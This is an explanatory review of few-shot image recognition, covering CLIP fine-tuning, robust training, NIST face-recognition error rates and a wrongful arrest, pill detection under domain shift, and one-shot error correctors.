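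Jiang and colleagues added noise only to the queries. With one example per class, their version of CLIP averaged 66.0% accuracy on 11 clean datasets and 54.2% on noisy ones. With sixteen examples per class, it averaged 77.6% and 62.5%. More examples raised both accuracies but did not reduce the loss from noise, presumably because the clean examples gave the model no information about noisy images. The researchers also chose some settings using extra labelled images, which a one-shot user wouldn't have.

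### Fine-tuning on the support set

If the old features don't suit the new domain, the obvious remedy is to change them using the support set. Liu, Deng and Shao (2026), in *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, do this with CLIP on the four domains of the 2020 benchmark. Their program turns each class name into a fixed text embedding. It then embeds the support images, measures how well each one matches the text for its own class compared with the others, and adjusts the image network to improve the match. It repeats this, usually 250 times, and then gives each query the label of the nearest text embedding.

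The program doesn't change the network's original weights. It adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are much thinner matrices that the program learns. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while B and A together have 24,576 if the shorter side of each is 16. Low-rank adaptation, as this technique is called, limits how much training on five photographs can change the network, but five labels are still far too few to determine 24,576 numbers in each of many layers.

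Liu and colleagues also replaced the class names with detailed descriptions of what each class looks like. Before fine-tuning, this raised accuracy on satellite images and crops by 8 to 22 points. After fine-tuning, the advantage shrank to between 0.7 and 3 points, mainly because training on the labelled images had corrected many of the same errors. On skin lesions and X-rays, the descriptions didn't help before fine-tuning but did afterwards, although the evidence for X-rays with one example was weak. So a description that works well without fine-tuning may not be the best choice when the model is fine-tuned.

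Fine-tuning is least useful with one example per class. In Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' tests, when the network had been pretrained on a different domain, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 3.80 points with one example per class and by 10.15 points with ten. When the network had been pretrained on the task's own domain, fine-tuning on one example per class lowered accuracy by 0.45 points.

Their procedure suggests why. It draws small practice episodes from the support set, and when a class has only one photograph, that photograph must serve as both support and query. The distance from an image to itself is zero whatever the network does, so the practice can push different classes apart but can't teach the network which differences within a class to ignore. The loss can also fall without any useful change. Suppose the squared distance from a photograph to the only other class is 2, which gives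 a prototypical network a loss of 0.13. Doubling the scale of the whole embedding raises the squared distance to 8 and reduces the loss to 0.0003, but every query keeps the same nearest prototype.

Fine-tuning can also fit the model too closely to the kind of picture in the support set. Fine-tuning on sixteen photographs per class raised the accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' system on ImageNet photographs from 63.0% to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on sketches of the same classes from 36.6% to 35.9%. The loss is small, but it is a reason for caution when examples and queries come from different sources, such as catalogue pictures of pills and snapshots taken at home.

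### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for a shift in the data in advance, rather than adapting it afterwards. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples, whereas robust training minimises the highest average loss on any dataset within a set distance of a reference dataset. The distance measures how much the points of one dataset must move to match the other.

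A single photograph makes a poor reference dataset, so Sun and Liu (2026), in *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning*, build one for each new class from the base classes used in training. Their method records the average and spread of each base class's embeddings, then measures how closely each labelled example of the new class resembles each base class. If a new bird is 70% like a finch and 30% like a sparrow, its reference is a mixture of the finch and sparrow distributions in those proportions.

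To score a query for a class, the program considers points that are close to the query and plausible under that class's reference. It then calculates

score = min over λ of [λρ + λε log E exp(f(y) ÷ λε)]

Here f(y) is the classifier's ordinary score at point y, E is the average over the plausible points, ρ sets how large a shift to prepare for, and ε controls the smoothing. The program chooses λ to make the result as small as possible. The logarithm acts as a soft maximum. For two equally likely points with scores of 1 and 3, an ordinary average gives 2, while the logarithm term gives 2.43 if λε is 1 and moves towards 3 as λε shrinks. The formula favours every class in this way, so training has to make the correct class score highest even when the other classes' scores are at their strongest.

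Sun and Liu pretrained a network on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the embeddings. With one example per class, their method reached 17.7% to 22.7% accuracy, depending on the noise. Plain fine-tuning reached about 10%, no better than guessing. A much simpler method, training on noisy copies of the examples, reached 15.3% to 21.9%.

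The comparison with plain fine-tuning probably overstates the advantage of Sun and Liu's method. With ten training images, their settings allow about 50 small updates, so fine-tuning may have stopped before it learned much. They also don't compare their method with the nearest-prototype rule, which needs no further training. With ten examples per class and the strongest noise, their method beat plain fine-tuning by about 17 to 18 points, but it beat noisy copies by less than one point.

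With one example per class, the method was still wrong more than three quarters of the time. It depends on matching each new class to the right old ones, and in Sun and Liu's simulations the matches became more accurate with more examples. Their theory includes an error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. The simulated new classes were also shifted versions of the old ones, so a correct match always existed. A network trained on birds may have no suitable old class to match to an X-ray, and using a mixture of finches and sparrows would prepare the classifier for the wrong shifts.

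## Deployed systems that rely on one example

Recognising a person from one earlier photograph is routine, although diagnosing a chest X-ray from one example of each condition is still close to guesswork. Border gates compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police search collections of millions of portraits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' face-recognition algorithms on large sets of photographs that it keeps private. Grother (2026) reviews the results in *Face Recognition*.

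### One stored photograph and a threshold

A face-recognition system enrols a person by passing a photograph of them through a neural network and storing the resulting embedding. Each person is a separate class, and the enrolment photograph is often the only example of that class the system has. The network learned to compare faces from earlier training on other people.

A face-recognition system calculates how similar a new photograph's embedding is to the stored one and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when the score for photographs of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two photographs of the same person falls below it. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more false non-matches, so the system's owner has to decide which error does more harm. Apple claims a false match rate of about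 one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

*NIST Symposium*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, notes that developers use different scales for the score, such as 0 to 1 or 30 to 70. The score is not a probability, and users can interpret it only if they know how often pairs of different people score at least that high. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm gave them a score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one such pair in two million would reach. The photographs were the same, so the improvement came from the algorithms and what they had learned beforehand.

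### Checking one person or searching a million

Verification compares a new photograph with one stored photograph, as at a passport gate. Identification compares the new photograph with those of everyone in a database, which gives many more chances for a false match.

Suppose the false match rate, p, is one in a million and the comparisons are independent. The chance that a stranger falsely matches at least one of N people is

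1 − (1 − p)^N

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a gallery of 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of producing at least one false match. For a million people the chance is 63%, and for 12 million a false match is almost certain, with an average of 12 per search. To keep the chance at 1% with a million people, the false match rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

Real comparisons aren't fully independent, because a gallery may contain a stranger's relatives or many people whose faces the network scores as similar. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also notes that some search algorithms do more than make N separate comparisons, so their error rates have to come from dedicated search tests.

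More than 350 algorithms have entered NIST's verification test. In March 2026, the one ranked 112th on border photographs failed to match 1.08% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The best algorithms do considerably better. Grother and colleagues show that one American company's rate of failing to match true pairs fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023, at the same false match rate.

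The same company's search algorithms missed 31% of enrolled people in 2018 and under 0.3% in 2023. The gallery held 1.6 million people, and 1% of searches for people outside it produced a false alarm. By the formula above, that false alarm rate would require a false match rate of about six in a billion comparisons.

Even so, most alarms can be false if few of the people checked are in the gallery. Suppose a system with these error rates checks 10,000 passers-by a day, ten of whom are in the gallery. It would usually find all ten but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right.

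### Poor photographs, ageing and demographic groups

Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it using other photographs of himself. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the new photograph showed him in profile or was taken 17 years later. With some harder photographs, the portrait ranked first with only a low score or did not reach the top 50.

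Poor photographs can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that photographs of different people can get a high similarity score when one image is only 32 by 24 pixels. Both kinds of error became more common as faces turned away from the camera. A high score is therefore less reliable when a picture is blurred than when it is clear.

A single enrolment photograph also goes out of date. Ten years after enrolment, one 2024 algorithm failed to recognise 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled in their early teens. It was most accurate for people who enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other algorithms handled ageing much better.

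Error rates also differ between demographic groups. False non-matches often come from poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Grother and colleagues report that one American algorithm's false non-match rate ranged from 0.16% to 0.54%, depending on country of birth. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are good. NIST suggests that this can happen when a group is under-represented in the training data. The network may then place that group's faces too close together, so two strangers from the group are more likely to score above the threshold used for everyone.

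An algorithm's average false match rate can be much lower than its rate for a particular group. Grother describes a verification algorithm with a threshold meant to give three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550. A search algorithm with a nominal rate of one false alarm per 500 searches had an actual rate of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

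### Why a search always names someone

A rule that picks the nearest match returns someone even when the person searched for is not in the gallery. Mei Ngan, a NIST researcher, had her photograph in a gallery with 12 million mugshots. When Grother and colleagues searched it with a photograph of her sister, ten algorithms put Ngan first. The weak scores were the only sign in the results that the match might be wrong.

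Open-set recognition systems can reject an input, usually by requiring a minimum score. Police face searches often have no minimum score and return a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. A search set to return eight faces will return eight even if the suspect isn't in the gallery. As Grother points out, the algorithm's false alarm rate is therefore 100% for anyone who is absent from the gallery, and only the reviewer can reject the candidates. Setting a minimum score doesn't guarantee caution, because an operator can lower it. In one of Grother's examples, a search returns no candidates with a minimum score of 45 and two with a minimum of 42.

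To set a threshold, developers compare many pairs of photographs of different people and choose a score that gives an acceptable false match rate, which is the share of those pairs that reach the threshold. They also compare pairs of photographs of the same person to measure how many true matches the threshold would reject. Measuring a very low false match rate takes a lot of data. A test set of 2,000 people, with one photograph each, gives about two million pairs of different people. At a false match rate of one in a million, only about two of those pairs would reach the threshold, so the estimate would be very uncertain. With 10,000 people, there would be about 50 such pairs.

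With one photograph of each of five bird species, a user can make ten pairs of different species but no pair of the same species, so the user has to take the threshold for a match from the base species.

Suppose photographs of a typical base species lie within 3 units of one another, so the user sets the system to reject any query more than 3 units from the support photograph. If males and females of a new species are 5 units apart and the support photograph shows a male, the system will reject the females. Raising the threshold to 5 would make it accept them, but also accept an unknown species 4 units away. The user can't tell from one photograph which threshold is better.

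A shared threshold works better for faces than for most other classes because developers can study many people with several photographs each, and different adults' appearances tend to vary in similar ways. The differences between demographic groups show that this similarity is only approximate.

### A wrongful arrest in Florida

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. He sued in June 2026, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Florida affiliate gives his side in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance pictures of the suspect through a face-search program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. The similarity score was 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful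 arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up, and police obtained a warrant. The ACLU of Florida says the warrant application left out several facts in his favour. The suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. A search of licence-plate records had found no trace of his car near the restaurant.

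The software mistakenly gave a high score to the wrong man from poor pictures. A score of 93 percent doesn't mean a 93 percent chance that the match is right. If Dillon's account is accurate, the police then made the mistake much worse by leaving out evidence against the match. The line-up was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The search had selected Dillon because he resembled the person in the pictures, so a witness could easily make the same error.

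### Recognising overlapping pills

A pill-recognition system has to find a pill in an image before it can identify it. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026) trained a detector on one of two photo collections, then adapted it to five new kinds of pill using one, five or ten labelled examples of each. CURE has 196 kinds of pill, each photographed alone under controlled conditions. MEDISEG has only 32 kinds, but its photos often show several pills together, sometimes in pill organisers and partly hidden.

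The most demanding test used 133 pictures of overlapping pills. The table separates pills that the detector classified correctly from those it missed.

| Earlier training | Examples per new pill | Correctly classified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 1 | 13.1% | 81.6% |
| CURE | 5 | 37.2% | 46.5% |
| CURE | 10 | 55.8% | 34.2% |
| MEDISEG | 1 | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| MEDISEG | 5 | 62.5% | 24.6% |
| MEDISEG | 10 | 74.0% | 21.0% |

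The detector trained on MEDISEG classified slightly more pills correctly with one example than the detector trained on CURE did with five. Earlier training on cluttered scenes therefore helped as much as several additional labelled examples. The labels may explain part of the difference, because in CURE the box that marks the pill covers the whole picture, so a detector trained on it learns little about finding a pill among other objects.

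Chu and colleagues also report about 99% accuracy after one example and conclude that classification needs very little data. But that figure is an average over the last 500 training steps, so it doesn't show how well the detector handles new pictures. They describe misclassification as fairly rare once the detector has found a pill. If both columns in the table are shares of the same total, as the training results suggest, the one-shot detector gave the wrong name to about 29% of the pills it found when trained on CURE and about 17% when trained on MEDISEG.

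Missed pills are still the more common problem, and someone who knows how many pills should be in the box can spot them by counting. A wrong name is harder to notice because it doesn't change the count.

### Correcting one observed error

A deployed pill detector might mistake a half-hidden white tablet for another drug. Retraining the model might fix this, but Gorban and colleagues point out that it can require all the original training data and may introduce new errors. They propose leaving the model unchanged and adding a small external corrector. The corrector receives the model's inputs, internal signals and outputs, and checks whether the current case resembles a known error. If it does, the corrector issues a warning and substitutes another answer. The owner can restore the original system at any time by removing the corrector.

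Recognising the error is a one-shot problem because there are many examples of normal operation but as few as one of failure. Tyukin and colleagues use much the same rule for this as for recognising a new class. If x is the embedding of the input that caused the error, the corrector changes the answer for any input whose embedding is at least a distance θ from the origin, measured in the direction of x. They set θ to x's distance from the origin, which fixes the observed error while affecting as few other inputs as possible.

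Suppose x is 0.9 from the origin and ordinary inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. In ten dimensions, their theorem limits the share of ordinary inputs that the corrector affects to about 1 in 8,000. But the corrector would miss a very similar error whose embedding reached only 0.85 in the same direction. Lowering θ to 0.5 would catch that error, but the limit on affected inputs would rise to about 12%, as in the earlier example of a new class. More dimensions would lower the limit again, provided the data spread out in many directions.

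The side effects can also add up. In ten dimensions, a thousand correctors that each affect 1 input in 8,000 could together affect up to 12% of inputs. Gorban and colleagues therefore developed a version with several correctors for data that form clusters. They report that it corrected errors and learned new classes when tested with an image network on CIFAR-10's small photographs. This shows the idea can work, but those photographs are much simpler than the range of inputs a deployed system may receive.

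A single error also isn't enough to show why the detector confused the two drugs. The cause might be a shadow, the overlap or the tablet's shape. A corrector that is too narrow will fix only pictures almost identical to the first, while one that is too wide may rename tablets that really are the other drug.

### Checks for the people who run the system

A claim that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" is too vague to rely on. Grother and colleagues suggest asking what false match rate it refers to, how large the gallery was, and whether the right person had to come first or could appear anywhere in a list. They also distinguish tests on stored images from tests with volunteers and tests in actual use. Tests on stored images can be very large, but they don't show how people behave in front of a particular camera or how well reviewers handle the results.

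In actual use, the operator may never find out who was an impostor. The operator can still estimate the false alarm rate by searching for consenting people who are known to be outside the gallery and counting the false alarms. If 300 independent searches produce none, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 searches with no false alarms. The operator should run this test separately for each main demographic group and repeat it as the gallery grows. If people review the matches, some of the test searches should go through review too, because a system that always returns candidates relies on reviewers to reject the false matches.

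Taking a second photograph at enrolment, preferably on another day, is a simple check on the first. If the two don't match, the operator can replace the worse one before it causes errors. The operator should also take the photographs directly where possible, since someone could otherwise submit a blend of two faces that matches both people. Software can reject blurred or badly lit pictures at this stage, which leads to more retakes but fewer missed matches later.

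An updated algorithm may need new embeddings and often scores on a different scale, so the operator should keep the original photographs and set the threshold again. Before adding a corrector, the operator can run it on a large set of past inputs that the system handled correctly and count how many answers change. The operator can also test it on a few new examples of the same error that were not used to design it, to see whether it fixes more than the original case.
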